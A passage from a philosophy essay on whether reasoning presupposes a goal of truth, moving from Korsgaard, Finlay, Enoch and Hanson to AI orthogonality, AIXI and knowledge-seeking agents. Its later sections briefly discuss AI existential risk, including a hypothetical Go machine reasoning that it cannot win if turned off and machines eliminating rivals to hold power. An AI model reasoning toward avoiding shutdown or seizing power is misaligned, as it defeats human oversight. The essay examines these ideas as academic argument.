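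Jane Friedman objects that our norms do not require us to acquire as much truth as possible. Someone who glances at her desk to find her water bottle may learn only that the bottle is there. She does nothing wrong by failing to learn that there is also a yellow highlighter in the pencil jar and a coffee cup beside the bottle.

Gélineau replies that Berker and Friedman treat truth as utilitarians treat pleasure, as something good that people should produce more of. He argues that "epistemic value" is only a *placeholder* that marks the role truth plays in explaining epistemic norms, and does not imply that true beliefs are worth producing. We can still explain why people should follow their evidence by pointing out that beliefs formed this way are likely to be true. On this account, we can assess each belief separately, by whether the person formed it in a way that made it likely to be true.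 The researcher's belief in God fails this test, no matter how many discoveries it leads to.

This answers Berker well but is hard to combine with Joyce's argument. If it rains, changing Mara's credences from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 makes her credence in rain less accurate, raising its penalty from 0.16 to 0.25. Her total score improves only because the penalty for her other credence falls from 0.36 to 0.25. Someone who assesses each belief separately cannot offset a loss on one proposition with a gain on another. A defender could allow such offsets among the beliefs a person has at one time but not between present and future beliefs. That restriction would again need a reason, and Gélineau's reason for ignoring the researcher's future discoveries was that we should assess each belief separately.

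Gélineau also accepts that his account leaves open why anyone should follow epistemic norms. It uses the norms' connection with truth to explain what they require, whether or not the person wants the truth or would gain from it. If this connection is all we mean by a goal, then the norms of reasoning in step 3 can presuppose a goal that nobody has to pursue.

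## Whether having goals already presupposes norms, and whether anyone can opt out

If step 2 is right, the standards for doing something well or badly always come from a goal. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) argues that anyone who has a goal is already subject to a norm, which is to take the means to that goal. Most philosophers accept this norm without argument and disagree only about whether practical reason requires anything more, such as morality. Korsgaard asks where the norm gets its authority.

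Her question is about reasoning as well as action. When Jim goes from intending to catch the first train to intending to get up early, he is reasoning, and he would be reasoning badly if he decided to stay in bed instead.

### Wanting something and setting out to get it

People want many things that they do nothing about. Jim can want to speak Portuguese and never study it without being irrational. But if he has decided to learn it, knows that he can't do so without studying, and still doesn't intend to study, he seems to be failing by his own standards.

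Kant called this stronger attitude *willing* an end. He held that people who will an end also will the means to it, insofar as reason has decisive influence on what they do. Lee, in *Kant on the Hypothetical Imperative*, sets the principle out step by step. In slightly shorter form, it says that for any person A whose actions reason decisively influences, any end E and any means M:

If A wills E, and M is indispensable to E and within A's power, then A wills M.

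Kant considered this principle analytic, meaning that it follows from the concepts involved. Korsgaard (1999) explains in *The Myth of Egoism* that to will something is to set oneself to cause it, and causing it involves using means. But reason does not always decide what people do, so they can fall short of the principle, which is why it is an imperative for them.

Her argument that goals presuppose a norm runs roughly as follows:

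1. Someone who has a goal, and does not merely want something, has committed herself to bringing it about.
2. She is therefore committed to the necessary means, and goes wrong if she keeps the goal without intending to take them.
3. So anyone who has a goal is subject to at least one norm.
4. This norm cannot get its authority from a further goal, because the further goal would require nothing of her unless she already had to take the means to it.

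The last step resembles the Tortoise's regress. Suppose a friend tells Jim that he should take the means to his ends because he wants to be someone who gets things done. Being that kind of person is one more end, and Jim still needs a reason to take the means to it.

If the argument works, an instrumentalist cannot derive every norm from a goal. Wrenn already accepts this one exception, and it does not follow that truth-preservation is another. But Korsgaard thinks this cannot be the only exception, because nothing would require us to take the means to our ends unless there were also ends that we ought to have. Her view has some appeal, since if nothing counted in favour of keeping a goal, Jim could always comply with the norm by dropping his goal when the alarm went off. Yet he might have good reason to keep a goal that nobody was required to have in the first place, so this does not establish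 her conclusion.

### Whether anyone can break the rule

Korsgaard agrees with Kant that a principle is a norm only if people can violate it. Some philosophers think that people always do what they believe will achieve their ends, so apparent failures are mistakes about the facts. Korsgaard objects that "you ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would then be only a prediction of what you would do if you understood your situation, much like "she ought to be home by now". Behaviour is not rational just because it is predictable. If people always cried and stamped their feet when criticised, nobody would conclude that reason required it.

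On her view, a heroin addict may understand that he has good reason not to take the drug, and take it anyway. If he tells himself that it will do no harm just this once, he is hiding his loss of self-control from himself, like someone who won't admit to having dozed off.

Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, defends Hume's position and denies that reason requires us to take the means to our ends. He thinks that such a norm would have to meet two conditions. People must be able to violate it, and it must be a reasonable thing to expect of them. He starts with the simple rule that people should take the means to whatever they want, and finds several problems:

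- Some means are beyond a person's powers, and she may not know about others.
- A man who plans to give his wife a sapphire ring may discover that he could get one only by stealing it. He should be free to give up the plan.
- Someone may value world peace but believe that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. We cannot reasonably expect her either to do this or to stop valuing peace, so the rule has to concern what people intend rather than what they want.

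Finlay arrives at a better rule. If you intend to achieve a goal, and believe that a certain action is possible for you and necessary for achieving it, you ought either to intend the action or to stop intending to achieve the goal. He considers this rule perfectly reasonable, but he argues that nobody can violate it, because intending a goal means intending to act so as to bring it about, which in his view is the same as intending the necessary means.

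One might object that a person can intend to do whatever is necessary without intending any particular action. Finlay considers a man who turns on a light so that he won't step on his kitten. The man knows this will also startle the fish, but he does not intend to startle it. Finlay answers that the man's belief about the light is of a different kind, because the man thinks turning on the light is what will let him see the kitten. In trying to see the kitten, he is therefore bound to try to turn on the light. Startling the fish does not help him see the kitten.

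If Finlay is right, when Jim lies in bed knowing he is about to miss the train, he no longer intends to catch it, however much he wishes he did. Finlay thinks a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette has also given up his resolution, perhaps for a new one that this cigarette will be the last. In an example of Korsgaard's, a woman who is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters walks away in terror when her turn comes. Finlay says that by then she is no longer determined to ride.

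These cases can't settle the dispute, because the people in them could behave and feel exactly the same on either description. Forgetfulness supports Korsgaard's view better. A woman who intends to post a letter may walk past the last postbox while thinking about something else. Most of us would say she still intended to post it and knew she had to stop. Finlay admits that lapses like this may seem genuine violations. He suggests that they may be failures of memory, or that the person does not really have the intention at that moment. But on the second suggestion, Jim would stop intending to catch the train every time he fell asleep.

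Interpreters of Kant have a similar dispute. Most take his principle about willing the means to be normative, but *Willing the End Means Willing the Means* argues that it is not. This disagreement resembles the one between Tolley and Leech over whether Kant's laws of logic describe thinking or provide a standard for it.

Korsgaard thinks the principles of reason both describe reasoning and set a standard for it, like the rules of English grammar. Those rules describe how people form sentences insofar as they are speaking English, and we also use them to correct their sentences. She calls modus ponens "a direction for thinking". If believing the premises merely caused someone to believe the conclusion, she would not have followed the direction, just as a person who falls off a cliff has not jumped. Similarly, to will an end, a person has to direct herself to the means.

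According to Finlay, Korsgaard argues that a person has to will things to exist as an agent. On her view, someone who abandoned her goals whenever they became difficult or dull would never really will anything and would be only a series of impulses. Finlay replies that this gives her a reason to persist fairly often, but not every time, just as people can skip brushing their teeth now and then. He also asks why she should mind not existing in this sense, since Buddhists, for example, reject the idea of a self. If she minds because she wants to exist as an agent, the norm depends on a desire.

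Finlay himself proposes that "ought" always refers to some end. Someone who says "Jim ought to get up early" is recommending it as a way of catching the train, and the claim can be true even if Jim has no idea when the train leaves. This supports step 2, but only in the way Wrenn's blackjack example does, since the end that makes an "ought" true need not be one the person has.

### The person who would rather not be an agent

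Korsgaard is a *constitutivist*, meaning she thinks that certain norms apply to people because of an activity they are engaged in, such as acting or reasoning. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), an influential objection to this view, David Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, who is as similar to an agent as possible but lacks whatever constitutivists consider essential to agency. If Korsgaard says that the shmagent is not really acting, the shmagent can reply that she never cared about acting and is happy doing something very much like it.

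Enoch compares her to someone who finds himself playing chess but does not care who wins and has no reason to care. A theorist of chess might tell him that trying to checkmate one's opponent is part of what it is to play. Enoch thinks the player could reasonably ignore this.

We can imagine a similar person in the case of reasoning. Suppose a woman knows that Mara is in Portugal, and infers from this that Mara is in Lisbon because she would like to visit Mara there. McHugh and Way could tell her that reasoning aims at getting things right, and that if she doesn't have that aim, she isn't reasoning. She could answer that she is content to do something else that also leaves her with beliefs.

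One reply is that she is in no position to ask why she should reason, because the question asks for a reason and she has to reason to judge any answer. A chess player can leave the board and then consider whether to go back, but nobody can stop reasoning in order to consider whether to reason. She could stop by taking a sleeping pill, but she could not consider the question while asleep.

This is a good reply to someone who asks the question sincerely. She has already accepted that some answers would be better than others, and if she could draw any conclusion she liked from an answer, no answer could satisfy or disappoint her. But the reply only shows that she is reasoning for now, and she might conclude that she would be better off thinking less. It also supports only the norms she needs to assess an answer, and getting from those to morality would take much more argument.

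Enoch argues that even if people cannot help engaging in an activity, they have no reason to obey its norms unless they also have a reason to engage in it. For example, a prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day cannot opt out, but being forced to play gives him no reason to try to win.

*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* questions Enoch's demand for a reason to be an agent. It argues that the nature of agency could in principle give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. This is plausible as a general point, since a man who had no reason to become a father still has reasons to look after his child. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from. If so, proving that nobody can stop being an agent may not be what constitutivists need. They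 still have to explain why agency is more like fatherhood than like the prisoner's chess.

### Two ways to escape a norm

Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, thinks this debate conflates two kinds of escape. Suppose a chess player ought to move her queen, but she has to take a phone call and never returns to the game. She has done nothing wrong even by the standards of chess, which have no rule about whether to keep playing. Hanson says she has *sidestepped* the norm, rather than complying with it or transgressing it. A norm has *jurisdictional escapability* if people can stop it from applying to them in this way.

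Suppose someone wears flip-flops to a formal dinner where etiquette forbids them. He has broken a norm that does apply to him, but one may doubt that this matters. Hanson calls this *normative escapability*. The norm has no force of its own, so a person can break it without doing wrong in any serious sense.

She takes jurisdictional escapability to be a mark of constitutive norms, because these norms govern an activity and do not apply to people who are not engaged in it. If people cannot stop an activity, they cannot escape its norms, but she thinks this would need a special explanation.

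Her argument that epistemic norms are constitutive begins with an example from Adam Leite. A man standing by a door at a convention centre idly notices that everyone who comes out has a dog. He has excellent evidence that the next person will have one too, but he is thinking about something else and forms no belief about it. He does nothing wrong, whereas anyone who believes a contradiction makes a mistake. So people can blamelessly fail to do what a positive epistemic norm requires, such as believing what the evidence supports, but they cannot blamelessly do what a negative one forbids.

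Hanson points out that chess norms have the same asymmetry. A player can fail to move her queen by leaving the game, but she can make a forbidden move with her knight only while she is playing. Hanson concludes that epistemic norms are probably constitutive norms of an activity, which she identifies as considering whether a particular proposition is true. The man at the convention centre can therefore escape the norm about the next dog without giving up forming beliefs altogether, just as someone playing several games of chess can leave one and continue the others.

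Hanson rejects two other explanations of the asymmetry. If epistemic norms had no force, people could break the negative ones blamelessly too. And not all epistemic norms are negative, because the man would be making a mistake if he were curious about the next dog and still drew no conclusion from his evidence. Some philosophers restrict epistemic duties to propositions that a person is considering. Hanson thinks this is roughly correct, and that constitutivism explains why.

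Her account handles Kelly's example of Russell's handedness sensibly. If Kelly comes across evidence that Russell was left-handed and goes on thinking about lunch, he avoids the norm, but if he concludes that Russell was right-handed, he violates it.

The weak point in Hanson's account is the activity she chooses. Someone may have come to believe years ago that the library is open on Mondays, and later that it is closed on Mondays, without connecting the two. He believes both even while asleep and considering nothing. Hanson mentions maintaining beliefs as another activity that epistemic norms might govern, and including it would cover this case. But people cannot stop maintaining their beliefs just by thinking about something else, so norms for maintaining beliefs would be harder to escape than she suggests.

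### Why the argument does not extend to morality

Hanson thinks that moral norms differ from epistemic ones because people cannot get out of them by stopping an activity. A driver who has injured a cyclist ought to call an ambulance, and he cannot escape this duty by refusing to think about the accident. Hanson tentatively classifies some familiar norms as follows:

| | The norm has force of its own | The norm has no force of its own |
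|---|---|---|
| People cannot leave its jurisdiction | Moral norms | Etiquette, fashion |
| People can leave its jurisdiction | Epistemic norms | Chess, sudoku |

A constitutivist about morality has to show that people cannot stop being agents, but a constitutivist about epistemic norms can accept that people often stop considering questions. This is compatible with the reply that nobody can stop reasoning while asking whether to reason. A person can stop considering any question, including that one, but she is still reasoning for as long as she considers it.

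Hanson thinks Enoch's objection is really about normative escapability, because Enoch thinks constitutivists could answer it by giving people a reason to be agents. On that interpretation, she argues, his chess example does not show that all constitutive norms lack force of their own, even though the norms of chess do. Many philosophers already believe that moral norms have such force as a brute fact, and Hanson sees no reason why a constitutive norm could not. Constitutivism is therefore compatible with *realism*, the view that there are irreducible facts about what people ought to do, though most philosophers have treated the two as rivals.

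This is a fair criticism of the inference from chess, but it doesn't answer much of Enoch's objection. He argued that a norm does not acquire authority just by being constitutive of an activity, and Hanson does not claim that it does. If the force of epistemic norms is a brute fact, constitutivism explains when they apply to people but not why they have authority. Hanson answers arguments that constitutive norms must lack this force, but she does not argue directly that epistemic norms have it.

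### Being subject to a standard and being moved by it

Suppose the man at the convention centre does start to wonder about the next dog, but is too tired to draw the obvious conclusion. An epistemic norm now applies to him and he falls short of it, yet he may feel no inclination to comply. The norm could even have the force Hanson attributes to it without motivating him at all.

Korsgaard argues that both older traditions have trouble connecting a norm with the person subject to it. Rationalists cannot explain how the requirement to take the means to our ends motivates us, and empiricists such as Hume cannot explain how it guides us. She hopes to solve both problems by basing the requirement on autonomy, a person's capacity to govern herself. Jim decided for himself to catch the train, so nobody else has to impose the requirement on him. But he made that decision last night, when he set his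 alarm, and it may not motivate him in the morning.

People can also meet a standard without being motivated by it. Mara may never have heard of truth-preservation when she infers from the forecast that it will rain. The burglar reasons carefully about the windows because he wants to get into the house.

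## Whether a general intelligence takes on the goal of reasoning

The burglar reasons well about the windows, but nobody would say that he lives for the truth. Steps 4 and 5 raise the same issue about anything that can reason well across many subjects, whether it is a person or a machine. Step 4 is that general intelligence includes reasoning by the norms, and step 5 concludes that a general intelligence has the goal those norms presuppose. That conclusion could mean any of four things:

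- *Epistemic standards apply to the system.* Its reasoning can be good or bad.
- *The system pursues truth as a means.* It tries to get things right because this helps it achieve something else.
- *The system pursues truth as a final goal.* It would want the truth even if the truth were useless to it.
- *The system acquires moral goals.* Reasoning well leads it to care about acting rightly.

Epistemic standards apply to the burglar, and he pursues truth as a means. But he need not value truth for its own sake, and he still steals. Step 4 is enough to show that epistemic standards apply to a system, because anything that reasons by a norm can follow it well or badly. The other conclusions need more argument.

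### The oughts behind a proof

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2019 that every factual claim relies on some claim about what ought to happen. Suppose Mara checks a proof and announces that the theorem is true. We can trust her only if she took the plus sign to mean addition, applied "every whole number" to each whole number, and remembered line 3 when she got to line 40. If she thought it did not matter whether she did these things, she could not justify saying that the proof works.

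Taylor thinks the same is true of seeing. Someone who believes there is a plate on her desk can defend the belief by saying that her eyes work well. She can support that by saying that her senses usually agree, but then she relies on her memory. At each stage she treats some part of her mind as a tool for getting things right, much as she expects a fork to pick up food. Taylor argues that if the tool is the person herself, she cannot consistently rely on it to do its job without accepting that she ought to do that job.

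When a critic pressed her, Taylor set out the argument as a proof. A is a reflective and reasonable agent, and X is something that A believes. In plainer words:

- T1: A believes X, and believes that she believes it.
- T2: A thinks that her belief comes from a process that works well, and that she is an essential part of this process.
- T3: So A thinks that she is doing her part well.
- T4: Nobody does this well by accident, so A thinks that she is trying to.
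- T5: To try to do something is to have it as a set-point, as a thermostat has a temperature that it maintains.
- T6: A would be incoherent if she believed that she had this set-point and did not have it.
- T7: So A has the set-point of doing her part well.

Taylor uses "ought" to mean something close to a set-point, a state that an agent acts to bring about. If the proof works, A is subject to a standard of accuracy and also acts to meet it.

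Taylor defends T2 with a point about probability. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that a plate is on the desk, and also thinks her eyes would show her a plate either way. Seeing a plate should then leave her probability at 0.5. If she becomes certain of the plate anyway, her beliefs do not fit together. The critic answers that A might have no beliefs about her eyes at all. Most animals have no concept of reflection, and many people seldom think about where their beliefs come from.

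The premise that nobody does this well by accident is also doubtful, because there is a third possibility besides accident and effort. Mara's eyes are reliable because natural selection made them so, without any effort from her. Taylor's argument is more convincing for checking a proof, which takes attention. But even there, people can be wrong about their own efforts. Alexei may sincerely believe that he is weighing the evidence about his wife fairly when he isn't, which would make him incoherent in Taylor's sense.

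At most, then, it follows that a reflective agent who takes her beliefs to be justified has reason either to try to be accurate or to stop regarding them as justified. This constraint supports the conclusion that such an agent pursues truth, but it does not show that she pursues it as a final goal. A burglar studying a lock's manual also has to interpret the diagrams correctly, but has that set-point only until the door opens. Taylor herself says that the oughts restrict what an agent does but do not determine it.

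### Theorem provers, cats and an ideal predictor

Readers of Taylor's argument offered counterexamples, including a program that proves theorems from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The program outputs "1 + 1 = 2" without any view about what it ought to do, and it would prove the same theorems if engineers built it into a larger system that had desires.

Taylor replied that the program cannot consider where its axioms came from. If we describe it as making claims, we are already interpreting it as something that could work properly or break down. A mathematician who relies on it also has to follow many oughts herself to make sure that it implements the axioms. Another reader added that a program printing random but grammatical statements would not count as a theorem prover, because it would follow no norms of reasoning.

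A second critic said that cats find their way around furniture without worrying about what they ought to do. One could say that a cat implicitly accepts that its eyes ought to inform it, but the critic thought one could say the same of a rock. Taylor answered that interpreting a rock this way explains nothing, whereas a cat would not steer by what it sees unless it took its vision to be informative. She added that cats are probably not reflective enough for her argument to apply to them.

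The last example was a Solomonoff inductor, an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. The length of a program depends on which computer runs it, and no observation determines which computer to use as the standard. A reader suggested that this choice might be the predictor's one "ought". Taylor said she instead meant what is compelling to an agent that reasons. Agents that do not reason may find none of it compelling, but then they do not make *justified* claims.

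This reply protects Taylor's thesis but may narrow it. If a system can predict the world extremely well without justifying anything, general intelligence might not require justification, in which case her argument covers people and reflective machines but not every general intelligence. One of her critics similarly complained that words such as "reflective" and "reasonable" already contain most of the oughts she derives from them.

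### Intelligence as skill with means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which a system could have without being reflective in Taylor's sense. Since a system can search for a good plan to achieve any goal, he concludes that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, which is the orthogonality thesis. His examples of such goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

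Bostrom avoids the word "rationality", which many philosophers use for something more demanding than intelligence. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. The man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

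Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a system might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong calls the thesis false if taken literally, because a system that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and no system could function if it took twenty years to check what its goal was. He defends a restricted version that excludes goals about the system's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. This version allows impossible goals, and one of his examples is constructing a disproof of modus ponens within classical logic. An intelligent system would soon work out that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, and could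 try to do so, presumably using modus ponens along the way.

Bostrom's definition makes step 4 easy to accept, since prediction and planning both involve reasoning. It also explains why nearly every intelligent system would pursue truth as a means to its goals. For example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips will make fewer if it has false beliefs about paperclip factories. Good's theorem makes this precise for free information that might change a decision. But nothing in the definition implies that an intelligent system would pursue truth as a final goal.

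### What changes in AIXI when the reward changes

Armstrong's main argument uses AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. At each step AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a number that serves as its reward. Its choice at step k is

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The parts of the formula are as follows:

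- a, o and r are the actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step that AIXI takes into account.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now on, which AIXI maximises.
- q is a program that might be producing everything AIXI observes, and U is a computer that can run any program. The condition under the last Σ picks out the programs that would respond to these actions with exactly these observations and rewards.
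- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations.
- The alternating "max" and Σ signs mean that AIXI plans ahead. It averages over what it might observe after each action, and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step.

The last sum does the predicting, and is in effect a Solomonoff inductor. A program drops out of it as soon as its output conflicts with what AIXI has observed. In Hutter's version the rewards are among the things to be predicted, so it is easier to see what happens with a slightly different agent, which calculates a utility u from its actions and observations. For this agent, u replaces the total reward, and the last sum becomes

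w = Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁…oₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

There is no u in this expression. A designer can therefore replace one goal with another and leave every prediction as it was.

For example, suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has observed. One is 3 bits long and outputs rain for tomorrow, and the other is 5 bits long and outputs sun. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent gives rain a probability of 0.8. The agent can put out either a bucket, which collects one unit of water if it rains, or a solar panel, which collects one unit of electricity if it is sunny.

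| Goal | Probability of rain | Expected utility of the bucket | Expected utility of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Electricity | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

The two agents do different things but expect the same weather. If a new observation ruled out the 3-bit program, both would become certain of sun.

No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Armstrong answers that a computer could in principle run weaker versions. He also imagines asking an AIXI-like agent to design an efficient machine for the real world with some goal G. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible would have to say that even this designer must fail, and that a human society would also fail to design one given a million years and a strong incentive. They would also have to say that no society could achieve G however motivated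 it was, which he thinks runs counter to everything we know about human nature.

In the argument about societies, Armstrong allows that the motive might be a threat, and people who make paperclips under threat do so to stay alive, not because they want paperclips. The argument therefore shows that intelligent beings can *work* towards almost anything, but not quite that they could have it as a final goal. AIXI does show this, but only for an agent with unlimited computing power. A real machine has to decide what to think about. One whose goal was to collect water would have little reason to study sunlight except as a sign of dry weather, so its goal would influence what it knew.

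A constitutive-aim theorist could also deny that AIXI reasons, because it never changes its rule for weighting programs, whereas McHugh and Way think that reasoners are disposed to override their habits of inference when these would lead to mistakes. But if AIXI is generally intelligent and does not reason, step 4 is false. If it does reason, it either has no aim of truth or has one that is compatible with any final goal. In both cases, the argument from steps 4 to 5 fails if "goal" means a final goal.

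### An agent whose goal is to learn

Truth, or at least knowledge, could still be the final goal of some systems. In 2011 Laurent Orseau described *knowledge-seeking agents*, which resemble AIXI but maximize learning instead of reward. In one version, the utility of a series of observations is −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave it beforehand. Less likely observations therefore have higher utility, and the agent learns more from them because they rule out more of the programs it had considered plausible.

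Suppose that such an agent gives rain a probability of 0.8 and can either watch the weather tomorrow or stay in a sealed room, where it knows exactly what it will observe. The room is worth −log₂ 1 = 0. Watching the weather is worth

0.8 × (−log₂ 0.8) + 0.2 × (−log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72,

so it watches, though it has no use for water or electricity. A water collector would not bother to watch the weather if it had already put out its only bucket.

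This measure works when the world follows a fixed program. If some events are random, an agent that values improbable observations could watch coin tosses forever, because they are always hard to predict, and learn nothing from them. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter dealt with this in 2013 by valuing an observation only for what it reveals about which hypothesis is true.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the clearest case of a system with truth as a final goal, but it has this goal because its designer chose it. It also uses the same rule as the water collector to predict from observations. Its goal affects which evidence it looks for but not what it concludes from that evidence. This is a problem for the view that the norms of inference must come from the reasoner's final goal, since these two agents have different final goals but follow the same norms.

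### Whether a general intelligence would reconsider its goals

People can ask whether their goals are worth having, but AIXI cannot. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this difference to criticise a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's first premise is that machines far more intelligent than people are a realistic prospect and would be out of our control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. In the second, it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal.

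They doubt that the thesis holds for general intelligence. A person whose parents had brought him up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of his life. To explain why a more intelligent machine would not do the same, they say, one would have to claim one of four things:

- It could not reflect on its goals.
- It could reflect on them but would not.
- It would reflect on them but never revise them.
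- It would revise them but not act on the new ones.

They object that people sometimes do all of this.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, rejects two of these claims. He argues that a machine that surpassed people in every way could certainly reflect on its goals, and that it could not have new goals and fail to act on them, because a machine's goals just are what it acts to achieve. He is less sure how often it would reflect, but he thinks it would rarely revise a final goal, because it would need a standard for comparing the old goal with the new one. A machine that wants paperclips and considers caring about ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and so would usually keep wanting paperclips.

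One exception is Häggström's example in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine starts caring about ecosystems. If the first machine agrees, the other will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The first machine agrees because doing so will result in more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that switched goals for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

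Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that a machine built to win at Go could think "I cannot win if I am turned off" but not "keeping a promise is better than not keeping it". Häggström answers that the machine could consider both thoughts but might reject the second. If its only goal is to win at Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", and keeping a promise may not do that. Rejecting a thought need not show a lack of intelligence, since greater intelligence makes people less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

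This reply assumes that "better" has no meaning independent of the machine's goals, which is part of what Müller and Cannon would deny. Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular for a similar reason, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind. But he is right that being able to reflect on a goal is different from having a reason to change it. Likewise, if a machine asked whether to pursue truth for its own sake, it would compare how many paperclips each option would produce. It would probably still value truth as a means, but might give it up where a false belief would lead to more paperclips, as Alexei gives up truth to save his marriage.

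### Goals that change with knowledge

In 2024 Taylor argued that agents' goals are not independent of their intelligence, but that their values need not all converge as they become more intelligent. She called this the *obliqueness thesis*, because oblique lines are neither perpendicular nor parallel. It opposes a strong form of orthogonality proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which holds that building an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

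One of Taylor's arguments is that people and machines state their goals in terms of what they think exists, and learning can change what they think exists. For example, suppose a machine's final goal is to reach the edge of the world. When it learns that the Earth is round, it can't keep its goal in the same form. It might decide that it had really wanted to travel far, or to reach the coast, but what it has learned doesn't determine which. Taylor thinks nobody has found a satisfactory general method for translating goals from an old picture of the world to a new one.

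Another argument is that one cannot always tell beliefs and values apart by what someone does. When Mara took her umbrella, she gave rain a probability of 0.4, and going without was worth 5 in dry weather and −10 in rain. Suppose instead that she gives rain a probability of only 0.25 but minds getting wet twice as much. The expected utility of going without is then

0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × (−20) = −1.25,

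instead of −1. If we double all her payoffs in rain, the value of every option is 1.25 times what it was, so she will always choose the same one. In general, we can multiply the probability of each state of the world by some positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and predict exactly the same choices. Taylor concludes that if beliefs change with intelligence, we should not expect values to be independent of it.

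She rightly considers this argument weaker. We could ask Mara how likely rain is, or watch what she says when someone pays her for accurate forecasts. AIXI's formula also keeps the two separate, even if we could not tell them apart from its behaviour.

Taylor's strongest point is that AIXI is a poor guide to real minds. An agent that can consider every program already has almost unlimited intelligence, so it cannot show how goals behave as intelligence grows. She prefers the example of *logical induction*, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For statements that can't be proved or disproved from the axioms, the method may end up with different probabilities depending on where it started, though it still adjusts them over time to fit its other probabilities. Taylor thinks values may behave in the same way, changing as an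 agent thinks more but not all converging on one point. She guesses that the angle between values and intelligence is about 3 degrees, which would put them very close, but admits she doesn't know what this number would measure.

If she is right, a designer cannot give a growing intelligence a goal and expect that goal to stay the same. But the machine whose goal was to reach the edge of the world discovered that there was no edge without coming to value truth for its own sake. It needed the truth as a means of finding the edge.

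### What competition might favour

The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) goes further than Taylor. It argues that when machines improve themselves and compete with others, those that pursue intelligence itself will tend to win, so greater intelligence will be the goal that lasts. It still accepts that a brilliant machine devoted to paperclips is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality.

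The argument is that a narrow goal takes effort to maintain. A machine that wants paperclips has to preserve its concept of a paperclip whenever its understanding of physics changes radically, and reject changes to itself that would make it more effective but less committed to paperclips. A rival that seeks only more knowledge and options doesn't have to do either. The usual reply is that the first machine can also seek knowledge and options in order to make paperclips later. The essay accepts this but suggests that such a machine would probably do so less well over a long period.

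The essay does not measure this disadvantage, which might be very small. A machine could store a description of a paperclip and consult it only when it was time to make some. One reader also objected that ants do very well without being clever. If small programs could copy themselves quickly and with few resources, huge numbers of simple ones might outcompete a few intelligent ones. The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. Another critic could not tell who held the view the essay attacked, since defenders of orthogonality had long discussed how an agent's goals might change when its picture of the world does.

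A machine with a narrow goal might also win early and then eliminate its rivals. The essay calls this the best objection to its argument, and answers that keeping power forever would still take enormous intelligence. That is plausible, but it only gives the winner another reason to value intelligence as a means.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly separates what is possible from what is likely. It criticizes people who argue only that intelligent machines with bad goals are possible and then expect hostile machines. AIXI can support only the claim about possibility, but that is enough to refute step 5, which says that a general intelligence *has* the goal, not that it probably will. Even if the selection argument succeeded, the final goal it predicts is intelligence. A machine with that goal would care a great deal about truth, but still as a means to something else.

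### From epistemic facts to moral ones

Taylor thinks that some of the oughts behind factual claims are moral. Mathematicians have to trust one another not to publish false theorems on purpose. She imagines 100 officials who keep a company's accounts one after another. Each would like to falsify the accounts, but wants more to know how much money the company has. None of them knows how many came before her, and they all reason the same way. An official who decides to falsify the accounts therefore has evidence that earlier officials did so too, in which case the figures in front of her are worthless. Taylor concludes that the official should not falsify the accounts.

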